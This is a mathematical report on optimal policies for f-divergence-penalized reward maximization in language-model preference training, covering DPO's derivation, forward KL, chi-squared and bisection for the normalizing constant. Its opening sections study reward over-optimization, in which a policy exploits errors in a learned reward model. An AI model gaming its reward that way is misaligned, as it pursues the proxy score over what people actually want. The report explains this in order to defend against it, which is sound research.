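# Closed-form optimal policies under f-divergence regularized reward maximization

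## The problem: maximizing reward with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, first to predict text and then to give the kind of response people prefer. In the second stage, they give each response a numerical score, called the reward, and adjust the model to increase its average reward. They also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the version that began this stage. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With this penalty, there is an explicit formula for the model that maximizes average reward minus the penalty. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged that formula to train a model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The KL divergence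 belongs to a large family called the f-divergences, and whether another member allows the same step depends on the derivative of the function that defines it.

Some notation first. A prompt x is the text a user supplies, and a response y is a complete reply to it. The policy π(y|x) is the probability a model gives to response y for prompt x. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, ordinarily the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning on good example answers, and training starts from it. Given a reward r(x, y) and a positive number β, the penalty coefficient, the problem for each prompt is:

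maximize over π:  E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β D_f(π, π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward when responses come from π, and D_f is the chosen f-divergence. The probabilities must be non-negative and sum to one. In practice we average the objective over many prompts, but if the policy's distribution on one prompt doesn't constrain its distribution on another, we can solve the problem separately for each prompt and often drop x from the notation.

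The problem is older than its use on language models. Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, posed it for reinforcement learning in general, with the previous policy in the role of π_ref. They also worked out the two extremes. As β falls to zero the optimal policy puts everything on the highest-reward action, and as β grows without limit the policy stops moving. (They write η for β. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, write 1/η, so a large η means a heavy penalty in one paper and a light one in the other.)

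### Why the penalty is there

The penalty is needed mainly because the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want. The reward normally comes from a second model, fitted to a limited set of human judgments, and is wrong in places. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the standard reason for the KL penalty is that maximizing a learned reward alone can steer the policy into the reward model's errors.

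*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a reference model produces three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature that is strong in the third response, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. This reward looks fine on samples from the reference model, since nearly all of them are the first two responses and it ranks those correctly. But maximizing it without a penalty puts all the probability on the third response, which lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4. The third response's reward is only 0.02 higher than the first's, and always producing it requires multiplying its reference probability by fifty. With the usual KL penalty and any β above about 0.006, putting all the probability on the first response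 scores higher than putting it all on the third.

The same thing happens at scale. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its judgments, and then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then declined. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data. Its model treats the rewards of different responses as independent Gaussian draws. The achievable gain then grows roughly like the square root of min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget. A budget much larger than log M therefore adds no gain and risks harm. Because the limit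 is logarithmic, ten times as much data raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law fitted with an R² between 97% and 99%.

Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty is also meant to keep the model's responses varied and stop them from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones.

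*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a last-resort hedge that caps the damage a bad reward can do without improving the reward. The same paper cites two large reasoning-training efforts that dropped the KL term. In at least one of them, the reward came from fixed rules rather than a model of human preferences, so there was less for a penalty to guard against. The case for some penalty is much stronger when the reward comes from preference data, as it does in everything below, but that doesn't settle which penalty to use.

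### f-divergences and their generators

Write u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for the density ratio, the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. An f-divergence averages some function of this ratio under the reference policy:

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(u)

The function f, called the generator, must be convex on the positive numbers and strictly convex around 1, with f(1) = 0. These requirements make D_f behave like a distance. The average of u under π_ref is the sum of π, which is 1. Because f is convex, the average of f(u) is at least f of that average, so D_f is never below f(1) = 0. Strict convexity around 1 means D_f is zero only when the two policies are identical. Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, traces the idea to Ali and Silvey, Csiszár, and Morimoto, who arrived at it independently in the early 1960s.

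*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the generators below for preference training. The last column comes from differentiating once more.

| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | f″(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 1/2 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of u − 1 | −1/2 below u = 1, +1/2 above | none (f has a corner) |
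| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | 2 |

In this report, reverse KL is the divergence of π from π_ref, Σ π log(π/π_ref), with generator u log u. It is the penalty in DPO and in most reinforcement learning from human feedback. Forward KL is the divergence of π_ref from π. Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use the names this way, but Belousov and Peters call u log u "KL" and −log u "reverse KL", as do Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025) in *f-PO*. When two papers seem to disagree about reverse KL, comparing their generators shows whether the name refers to the same divergence in both. Sason gives the general rule that swapping the two arguments of a divergence replaces f(u) with u f(1/u), which turns u log u into −log u.

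Wang and colleagues considered alternatives to reverse KL mainly because it tends to concentrate a model on a few modes of the reference distribution, which reduces diversity. Wu and colleagues were more concerned about over-optimization, and cite work in which a penalty with a chi-squared term limited it better.

Other work on alignment uses f-divergences differently. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, and Han and colleagues first fix a target distribution and then minimize an f-divergence between the policy and that target, so every choice of f has the same optimum, provided the model is flexible enough to reach it. In the objective above, f defines the penalty for leaving π_ref, so changing f changes the optimal policy. Go and colleagues note that when the penalty is reverse KL, maximizing the penalized objective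 is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL to a particular target.

### A case with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), their rewards are (0, 1.6, 2), and β = 0.5. The less likely a response is, the higher its reward, though the third response is only slightly better than the second.

A policy that stays at the reference has an expected reward of 0.88 and no penalty. A policy that always chooses the third response has a reward of 2 and density ratios (0, 0, 5), and its penalty depends on the divergence. With reverse KL, the penalty is 0.80 after multiplying by β, which leaves a net reward of 1.20, more than the reference policy's 0.88. With chi-squared, the penalty is 2 and the net reward is zero. With forward KL, the penalty is infinite, since −log u has no upper limit as u falls to zero. The optimal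 policy need not be either of these two, and finding it requires the derivative of f.

### Two facts about the generator

Adding a(u − 1) to f, for any constant a, leaves the divergence unchanged because the extra term averages to a(Σπ − Σπ_ref) = 0. Sason also states the converse, that two generators give the same divergence for every pair of distributions only if they differ by a term of this form. The derivative f′ changes only by the constant a, so differences such as f′(u₁) − f′(u₂) are unaffected. This explains many apparent discrepancies between papers. For example, Belousov and Peters write the generator of reverse KL as u log u − (u − 1), whose derivative is log u, while Wang and colleagues give the derivative as log u + 1. Similarly, u² − 1 and (u − 1)² both generate chi-squared.

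Multiplying f by a constant multiplies the penalty by the same constant. Doubling f and halving β leaves the objective unchanged, so a value of β is hard to interpret until the scale of f is fixed. A natural way to fix the scale is to compare penalties near the reference policy, where all smooth f-divergences are approximately proportional to one another. Sason shows that as π approaches π_ref, with the density ratios tending to one, D_f behaves like ½ f″(1) times the chi-squared divergence. Two penalties therefore have the same strength for small departures from π_ref when their values of β f″(1) are equal, and β is directly comparable across divergences only if their generators have the same f″(1).

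Matching f″(1) equalizes the penalties only close to the reference, as the three-response case shows. When the policy moves slightly, from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.48, 0.31, 0.21), both KL divergences are 0.00082. So are Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared, once Jensen-Shannon is doubled and chi-squared halved to bring f″(1) to 1. When the policy puts all its probability on the third response, reverse KL is 1.61, forward KL is infinite, and the scaled Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared divergences are 1.69 and 2. Total variation doesn't match the others even close to the reference, because its generator has a corner at u = 1. Its penalty for a small move is proportional to the size of the move rather than to its square, and is 0.02 for the small move above.

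This matters when interpreting experiments. Belousov and Peters scale their family so that f″(1) = 1, which is why their chi-squared generator is ½(u − 1)². Wang and colleagues do not rescale, and they set β to 0.1 for their DPO variants in their tests on film reviews. Their Jensen-Shannon penalty was therefore half as strong as their reverse KL penalty near the reference, which may explain some of any difference between the two runs. Divergences with the same name can also differ in scale. The Jensen-Shannon generator in the table gives twice Sason's Jensen-Shannon divergence, while his total variation is twice the one in the table.

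### Preference pairs, and the question

People find it hard to put a number on a response and easier to say which of two is better. The usual data are therefore preference pairs: a prompt, a response y_w that the annotator preferred, and a response y_l that lost. To connect such choices to a reward, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that y₁ beats y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),  with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

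With the rewards above, an annotator would choose the third response over the second about 60% of the time, and over the first about 88% of the time. To fit a reward model, we minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the data, which maximizes the probability of the observed choices.

Predicted choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change them. It doesn't change the optimal policy either, because expected reward rises by 10 for every policy π. Rafailov and colleagues call two such rewards equivalent and observe that recovering any one reward in an equivalence class is enough.

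The standard pipeline fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it, which requires training more than one large model and generating new responses throughout the second stage. If we could write the reward in terms of its optimal policy, we could substitute that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy, the only remaining unknown, directly to the preference pairs. The resulting loss is usable only if it does not involve a sum over all possible responses, which are too many to enumerate. So for a given f, we need to know whether the difference in reward between two responses can be computed from the density ratios of those two responses alone.

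## Why the normalizing constant cancels under reverse KL

Under reverse KL, we can compute the difference in reward between two responses from just two density ratios. The formula for the optimal policy contains a sum over every possible response, but this sum cancels when we subtract one reward from the other.

### The optimal policy

For one prompt, the objective is the average under π of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Define

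Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the partition function. Dividing by it makes the probabilities π\* sum to one. Taking logarithms of the second line gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of the reward in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel:

E_π[r] − β KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*)

The first term on the right doesn't involve π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the only optimal policy, and β log Z is the highest net reward any policy can reach. Rafailov and colleagues prove the result this way, though they credit the formula to earlier reinforcement learning papers, the oldest from 2007.

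In the three-response case, with β = 0.5, the formula gives Z = 18.78 and these values:

| Response | π_ref | r | exp(r/β) | π\* | u | β log u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.053 | −1.466 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1.6 | 24.5 | 0.392 | 1.306 | 0.134 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 54.6 | 0.581 | 2.907 | 0.534 |

The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.79 and a penalty of 0.32. Its net reward of about 1.47 equals β log Z and exceeds the 1.20 from always choosing the third response and the 0.88 from keeping the reference policy. The second response keeps 39% of the probability because its reward is only 0.4 below the third's and the reference policy gives it more probability than the third.

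### From the policy back to the reward

The same formula, solved for the reward, reads

r(x, y) = β log u + β log Z(x)

Adding 1.466 to each entry in the last column of the table gives the three rewards. The differences between rewards can be computed from the two policies without knowing Z. The third response's reward exceeds the second's by 0.534 − 0.134 = 0.4, and the second's exceeds the first's by 0.134 − (−1.466) = 1.6.

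For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over all possible texts, so it is too large to compute exactly and hard to estimate by sampling. It equals the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, but the exponential makes rare responses with very high rewards dominate that average, and a sample of ordinary size will usually miss them. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates the noise in this estimate for rewards that follow a standard normal distribution. At β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take roughly 10^40 samples.

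### The DPO loss

The Bradley-Terry model needs only r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so the subtraction removes it:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log u₁ − β log u₂ )

We now replace the unknown optimal policy with the model being trained, π_θ, and maximize the probability of the choices that annotators made. This gives the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

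−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Each pair requires four probabilities, two from each model.

Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, weighted by σ(β log u_l − β log u_w). The weight is one half when the policy starts at the reference, approaches one when the policy strongly favors the wrong response, and falls as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

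Dropping Z loses no information if the data determine the reward gaps. In the three-response case, the two gaps make u₂ equal to exp(3.2) times u₁ and u₃ equal to exp(4) times u₁. The probabilities must sum to one, so 0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.2u₃ = 1, which makes u₁ equal to 1/18.78, or 1/Z. A language model's output layer enforces this sum automatically, so the policy is scaled correctly without anyone calculating Z.

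Rafailov and colleagues also show that writing the reward as β log u does not restrict which preferences the model can express, provided π_ref gives every response positive probability. Any set of rewards has exactly one shifted version that takes this form, the one with Z = 1. The last column of the table gives this version for the example.

All this depends on the data connecting the responses. If the data compare only the second and third responses, the loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities at about 1 to 1.48 but does not fix their total. The policy (0.90, 0.04, 0.06) fits these comparisons as well as the optimal policy does, though it gives the worst response 90% of the time. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trace this weakness to the missing partition function. They add a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two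 responses in a pair, adjusted for length, near its value under the reference model. The penalty raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, by a relative 20% or more. It is an imperfect substitute for the missing constraint, since the optimal policy need not preserve a pair's total probability. In the three-response case, the total for the second and third responses should rise from 0.5 to 0.97.

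The normalizing constant cancels because it adds a term to the reward that depends only on the prompt, and because the model of human choice uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt. The first condition depends on the divergence and the second on the kind of feedback, so we can vary them separately.

### Feedback that removes the constant

The normalizing constant cancels for any feedback model whose predictions stay the same when every reward for a prompt rises by the same amount, such as Bradley-Terry.

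Annotators sometimes rank several responses instead of choosing between two. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks a response as the best with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. Since exp(r) equals u^β times Z^β, the factor Z^β appears in both the numerator and denominator of each choice's probability and cancels. In the example, the probability of ranking the third response first, the second next and the first last is 0.554 × 0.832, about 0.46, whether we compute it from the rewards or from the density ratios.

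The normalizing constant also cancels when judges can declare ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bradley-Terry with two older models that give ties their own probability. In the Rao-Kupper model, the first response wins with probability σ(d − α), where d is the reward difference and α is a threshold below which judges have trouble telling two responses apart. The paper sets α to log 3, so that equally good responses tie half the time. With a gap of 0.4, the third response then beats the second 33% of the time, loses 18% of the time and ties 49% of the time. The threshold applies to d, where the constant has already cancelled. The Davidson model uses a different formula, but it too depends on the rewards only through d, so the constant cancels there as well.

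In Chen and colleagues' translation and summarization experiments, adding near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one response still labeled the winner, made performance worse. Adding the same pairs to training with the two new losses, labeled as ties, did not cause this drop. Chen and colleagues point out that the formula for the reward difference comes from the penalized objective and does not depend on Bradley-Terry, which is why they could easily replace the choice model.

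Z(x) cancels even when the loss doesn't come from a probability model. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, write three well-known methods as functions of one quantity, z = β log u_w − β log u_l. DPO uses log(1 + exp(−z)), SLiC uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), and IPO uses the squared loss (z − 1)². As z grows, the DPO loss keeps decreasing, the SLiC loss stays at zero once z reaches 1, and the IPO loss rises once z passes 1. None of these losses contains Z(x). Neither does the loss in REBEL, which applies when the numerical rewards of both responses are known and fits the difference in β log u to the difference in reward by least squares.

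### Feedback that leaves it in

Most users give one answer a thumbs up or a score instead of comparing two. To fit a policy to a single score r, we need β log u = r − β log Z(x), and Z(x) does not cancel because there is no second response to subtract. Researchers have tried learning the constant, estimating it from samples, and changing the reward so that it is known.

Richemond and colleagues learn it. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains a second function V(x) alongside the policy and minimizes the average of

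½ ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β log u )²

"Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment", which introduces DRO, proves that the only exact solution is the optimal policy together with V(x) = β log Z(x), as long as the data cover the same responses as the reference policy. In the running example, scores for all three responses give three equations. The probabilities must also sum to one, which gives a fourth, so there are enough equations to find the three probabilities and V. With only the third response's score, any V above about 1.2 fits, because the policy can adjust that response's probability to match. A dataset with one response per prompt therefore relies on V generalizing across prompts. In tests with models of up to 3 billion parameters, DRO did better than KTO, an earlier method for single ratings.

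*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) states that training two functions together can be unstable, and instead estimates the partition function from sampled rewards. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do something similar for mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Before training, they draw eight responses per prompt from the reference model and compute β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β). They then fit the policy to one new response at a time. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 76.2% on MATH500 after 11 hours, compared with 73.2% after 20 hours for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

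The figures of eight and 10^40 samples come from very different problems. Brantley and colleagues use rewards of 0 and 1 and a β of 0.5 for this estimate, so exp(r/β) can only be 1 or about 7.4, and no rare response can dominate. The estimate is still biased because the logarithm is nonlinear, but they show that the bias shrinks quickly with more samples if the reference model has a reasonable chance of solving the problem. They then train the policy with a β of 0.001, so the constant they subtract is not the exact normalizing constant for the policy they are fitting. Their good results are therefore stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for the estimate of Z.

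Matrenok and colleagues change the reward. They replace each response's score with its quantile, the share of reference responses that score no higher. If scores are continuous, the quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards looked like, and the partition function is an elementary integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β (exp(1/β) − 1)

The normalizing constant Z is the same for every prompt. At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so the target for a response at quantile q is log u = (q − 0.77)/0.1. Training should raise the probability of responses in the top 23% of what the reference model produces and lower the rest, and even the best response should become only about ten times as likely as before. On LeetCode programming problems, the method passed 32.7% of test cases on average, against 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL. The method still needs samples,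 because finding the quantiles requires generating and scoring reference responses. It also maximizes a different reward from the original, since a response slightly better than its rivals can have the same quantile as one that is far better, although Matrenok and colleagues allow further transformations of the quantile to restore some of the original reward's shape.

A learned constant can also provide useful information. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) studies a method that learns log Z(x) while training on problems with checkable answers. For a fixed policy, the best-fitting β log Z(x) equals the previous policy's success rate on the problem plus β times the KL divergence of the previous policy from the current one. When the two policies are close, β log Z(x) is nearly the success rate, which measures how hard the problem is. DPO can't learn this quantity because its loss is the same for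 any value of the constant.

#### Good-or-bad labels and thresholds

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) learns from responses individually labeled good or bad. It is based on the observation that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. A good response contributes σ(β(log u − z₀)) to the quantity being maximized, and a bad one contributes σ(β(z₀ − log u)). The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference policy.

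If z₀ were a fixed number, the normalizing constant would remain, because the threshold log u = z₀ would correspond to a reward of β z₀ + β log Z(x), which varies by prompt. The constant would cancel if z₀ were the exact KL divergence for each prompt. That divergence is the average of log u under the policy, so log u − z₀ compares a response's log u with the policy's average for the same prompt. At the optimum, this difference equals the response's reward minus the policy's expected reward, all divided by β. For the third response in the example, both calculations give 0.42.

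KTO doesn't compute the exact divergence, because that would require sampling from the policy throughout training. Instead, it pairs prompts with responses to other prompts in the same small batch, averages log u over these mismatched pairs, and uses the result for the whole batch. Richemond and colleagues criticize KTO for assuming that one number can serve for several prompts with different partition functions. Still, the rough estimate seems better than none. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z₀, scores fell by 4.0 points on school mathematics problems and by 3.6 on a broader reasoning test.

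#### Comparisons across prompts

If two responses answer different prompts, the partition functions need not cancel, because the difference in reward contains β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂). Suppose a second prompt has the same three responses and reference probabilities as the running example, but every reward is higher by 1. Its optimal policy is identical, so all the density ratios match. The third response has a reward of 2 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, and this difference comes entirely from the partition functions, so it can't be determined from the policy.

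Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, compare a good response to one prompt with a bad response to another, to get more use from the data. They give less weight to pairs whose prompts are less similar, and ignore the difference in log Z on the assumption that similar prompts have similar partition functions. This seems reasonable for two wordings of one question. It is harder to defend for two similar-looking problems of which the reference model can solve only one, because their values of Z may differ greatly.

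### Why the same formula fails for other divergences

The other condition concerns the divergence. Under reverse KL, the derivative of the generator is f′(u) = log u + 1, and its inverse is (f′)⁻¹(s) = exp(s − 1). The optimal policy is therefore π_ref times (f′)⁻¹(r/β), divided by whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor exp(−1) disappears into that divisor. It's natural to guess that the recipe works for any f, and Wang and colleagues begin with this formula before moving to a different one:

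π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (f′)⁻¹( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives r = β f′(u Z(x)). Because Z(x) is inside f′, it generally does not cancel when one reward is subtracted from another. For forward KL, where f′(u) = −1/u, the difference between two rewards is (β/Z(x)) (1/u₂ − 1/u₁). The unknown Z(x) scales this difference, as if each prompt had its own penalty coefficient. Wang and colleagues note that only reverse KL avoids this problem, and that estimating Z(x) by sampling could be expensive and noisy.

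More seriously, the formula doesn't give the optimal policy. For forward KL, (f′)⁻¹(s) = −1/s. In the running example, r/β is 0, 3.2 and 4, so the first response gets −1/0, which is undefined, and the others get −0.31 and −0.25. Leaving out the first response and dividing by the negative total would make the remaining numbers positive, but it would also raise the second response's probability relative to the third's, even though the third has the higher reward.

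Subtracting a constant from all the rewards can avoid the negative values without changing the true optimum, but the resulting policy depends on the constant. Subtracting 3 gives the policy (0.287, 0.369, 0.344), in which the second response is the most likely. Subtracting 2.5 gives (0.214, 0.357, 0.429), in which the third is. Both are valid probability distributions, but they can't both be optimal, because the problem is the same.

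This test rules out every divergence except reverse KL. Write g for (f′)⁻¹ and s for r/β, and assume that f has a positive second derivative, so that g is smooth and increasing. Adding the same amount to all the rewards shifts every s by some t. For the policy to stay the same, the shift inside g must amount to a factor outside it:

g(s + t) = K(t) g(s)  for all s and t

Density ratios are positive, so we can take logarithms: log g(s + t) = log K(t) + log g(s). Differentiating with respect to s shows that log g has the same slope at s + t as at s. Since t is arbitrary, the slope is a constant k, which is positive because g is increasing. Then g(s) = A exp(ks) for some positive A, and inverting gives f′(u) = (1/k) log(u/A). Integrating, and using f(1) = 0, we get

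f(u) = (1/k) u log u + a(u − 1)

for some constant a. Apart from the harmless term a(u − 1) and a rescaling of β, this is the generator of reverse KL. Conversely, any generator of this form passes the test, with K(t) = exp(kt).

The proof rules out a formula, but other divergences may still have a usable loss. For them, the requirement that probabilities sum to one introduces a number λ(x), which is subtracted from the reward inside (f′)⁻¹. Applying f′ to both sides turns λ(x) into an added term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels just as β log Z(x) does, unless the optimal policy gives some response zero probability. In that case, a second unknown appears that varies from response to response.

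## The optimal policy for a general f-divergence

If f is strictly convex and differentiable, and a prompt has finitely many responses, exactly one policy is optimal. The density ratio it gives a response depends only on that response's reward and on λ(x), a normalizing constant shared by all responses to the prompt. For most divergences λ(x) has no closed form, but a computer can find it quickly when there are few responses. With infinitely many responses, there may be no suitable λ(x) and no optimal policy.

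### Deriving the formula

Fix a prompt and leave out any response that π_ref can't produce. The method of Lagrange multipliers assigns a multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and a non-negativity multiplier ν(y) to each response. The Lagrangian is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(u(y)) − λ (Σ π(y) − 1) + Σ ν(y) π(y)

Because the objective is concave and the constraints are linear, a policy is optimal if some λ and ν satisfy the four Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions:

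- Stationarity: r(y) − β f′(u(y)) − λ + ν(y) = 0 for every response.
- Primal feasibility: Σ π(y) = 1, and π(y) ≥ 0 for every response.
- Dual feasibility: ν(y) ≥ 0 for every response.
- Complementary slackness: ν(y) π(y) = 0 for every response.

The term β f′(u) is the marginal penalty, the rate at which the total penalty changes as a response gains probability. For every response with positive probability, the reward minus the marginal penalty equals λ. If this difference were larger for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the net reward. In the three-response case under reverse KL, the marginal penalties β log u + β are −0.966, 0.634 and 1.034. Subtracting them from the rewards 0, 1.6 and 2 gives λ = 0.966 each time.

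We can now solve for the policy. If π(y) is positive, complementary slackness makes ν(y) zero, and stationarity becomes f′(u) = (r − λ)/β. Strict convexity makes f′ strictly increasing, so we can invert it to find u.

If π(y) is zero, stationarity becomes β f′(0) = r − λ + ν, where f′(0) is the slope of f at zero. Since ν is not negative, (r − λ)/β is at most f′(0), which is possible only if the slope is finite. If the slope is −∞, moving a small enough probability to an unused response always increases the objective, so the optimal policy gives every response positive probability.

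The two cases combine into one formula:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) ψ( (r(y) − λ)/β )

ψ(s) = 0 if s ≤ f′(0), and ψ(s) = (f′)⁻¹(s) if f′(0) < s < f′(∞)

Here f′(∞) is the limit of f′(u) as u grows, which may be finite or infinite. Latham and Moharrami (2026) prove in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that this formula gives the unique optimum for a finite set of responses. They write η for β and τ for λ(x). Their λ is a multiplier that enforces a minimum reward for a second group of people, and setting it to zero gives the problem here. Wu and colleagues state the formula for generators whose slope at zero is −∞, so they don't need the zero branch.

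Since ψ never decreases, a response with a higher reward never gets a lower density ratio. Adding a constant to every reward raises λ by the same constant. The value of λ also depends on how a paper writes the generator, because adding a(u − 1) to f lowers λ by βa. For example, λ is β log Z − β with the generator u log u, and β log Z with u log u − (u − 1).

### In what sense this is a closed form

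Wu and colleagues call the formula a closed-form solution, but it contains λ(x), which we have to find by making the probabilities sum to one. Under reverse KL, the exponential turns the subtraction of λ into a division, and Z follows directly. Roulet, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences* that other choices of f don't give closed-form expressions.

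That is slightly too strong. With the chi-squared generator (u − 1)², λ is simply the average reward under the reference policy, as long as no response falls to zero probability. For forward KL, the sum condition is

Σ π_ref(y) β/(λ − r(y)) = 1

Multiplying out the denominators gives a polynomial in λ whose degree is the number of distinct rewards. Roulet and colleagues solve the two-response case, where forward KL and Jensen-Shannon give quadratic equations and the squared Hellinger divergence, with generator (√u − 1)², gives a quartic. With five or more distinct rewards, the polynomial generally has no solution in radicals. Under forward KL, if we choose λ first, the equation gives β directly. In the three-response case, λ = 2.2 gives β = 0.579.

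The formula is therefore in closed form except for one number per prompt. Preference learning doesn't require this number if it cancels, but calculating a probability does.

### Why exactly one λ works

Let S(λ) be the total probability that the formula assigns:

S(λ) = Σ π_ref(y) ψ( (r(y) − λ)/β )

Raising λ lowers the argument of ψ for every response. S is therefore continuous and never increases as λ rises, and it strictly decreases wherever it is positive. If S is at least one at some λ and at most one at a larger λ, it equals one at exactly one point between them.

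Let r_max be the highest reward and q the reference probability of a response with that reward. At λ = r_max − β f′(1/q), that response has a density ratio of 1/q and contributes q × 1/q = 1 to S, so S is at least one. At λ = r_max − β f′(1), the same response has a density ratio of 1 and no other response has a higher ratio, so S is at most one. Therefore, λ(x) exists and is unique for any finite set of responses.

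### The dual problem

A second route to λ(x) begins with an upper bound on what any policy can achieve. The density ratios average to one under π_ref, so we can add λ to the net reward and subtract λu from each response's term without changing the total:

net reward = λ + Σ π_ref(y) [ (r(y) − λ) u(y) − β f(u(y)) ]

Each bracket is at most β f\*((r − λ)/β), where f\*(v), the convex conjugate of f, is the largest value of vt − f(t) over all t ≥ 0. This gives a bound for every λ:

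net reward ≤ λ + β Σ π_ref(y) f\*( (r(y) − λ)/β )

The dual problem is to minimize the right-hand side over λ, which is a single unknown regardless of the number of responses. The derivative of f\* is ψ, so the derivative of the right-hand side is 1 − S(λ), which is zero exactly at the normalizing constant. At that λ, the policy from the formula maximizes every bracket and reaches the bound, so it is optimal. It is also unique, because strict convexity gives each bracket only one maximizer.

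For reverse KL, the smallest bound is β log Z, the best net reward from the previous section. For forward KL in the three-response case, the smallest bound is 1.391, at λ = 2.162. Any other permitted λ also gives a valid bound. At λ = 2.2 the bound is 1.394, so we can use even a rough value of λ to bound how much a policy could still gain.

Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026) prove in *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* that the dual has no gap when the solution is interior. They also show that penalizing the divergence and capping it give the same policy. For example, the forward KL optimum above has a divergence of 0.54 from the reference, and no policy with a forward KL divergence of at most 0.54 has a higher expected reward. Such a policy would also have a higher net reward, which is impossible because the optimum maximizes net reward.

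### Computing λ by bisection

Since S is decreasing and we know two values on either side of the solution, we can find λ by repeatedly halving the interval. Roulet and colleagues give this algorithm for any strictly convex, differentiable f. In the notation used here, their starting interval is

r_max − β f′(1/q) ≤ λ ≤ r_max − β f′(1)

(They work with r/β, so their unknown τ is λ/β.) At each step, the algorithm computes S at the midpoint. If S is above one, λ must be larger, so the algorithm keeps the upper half. Otherwise it keeps the lower half.

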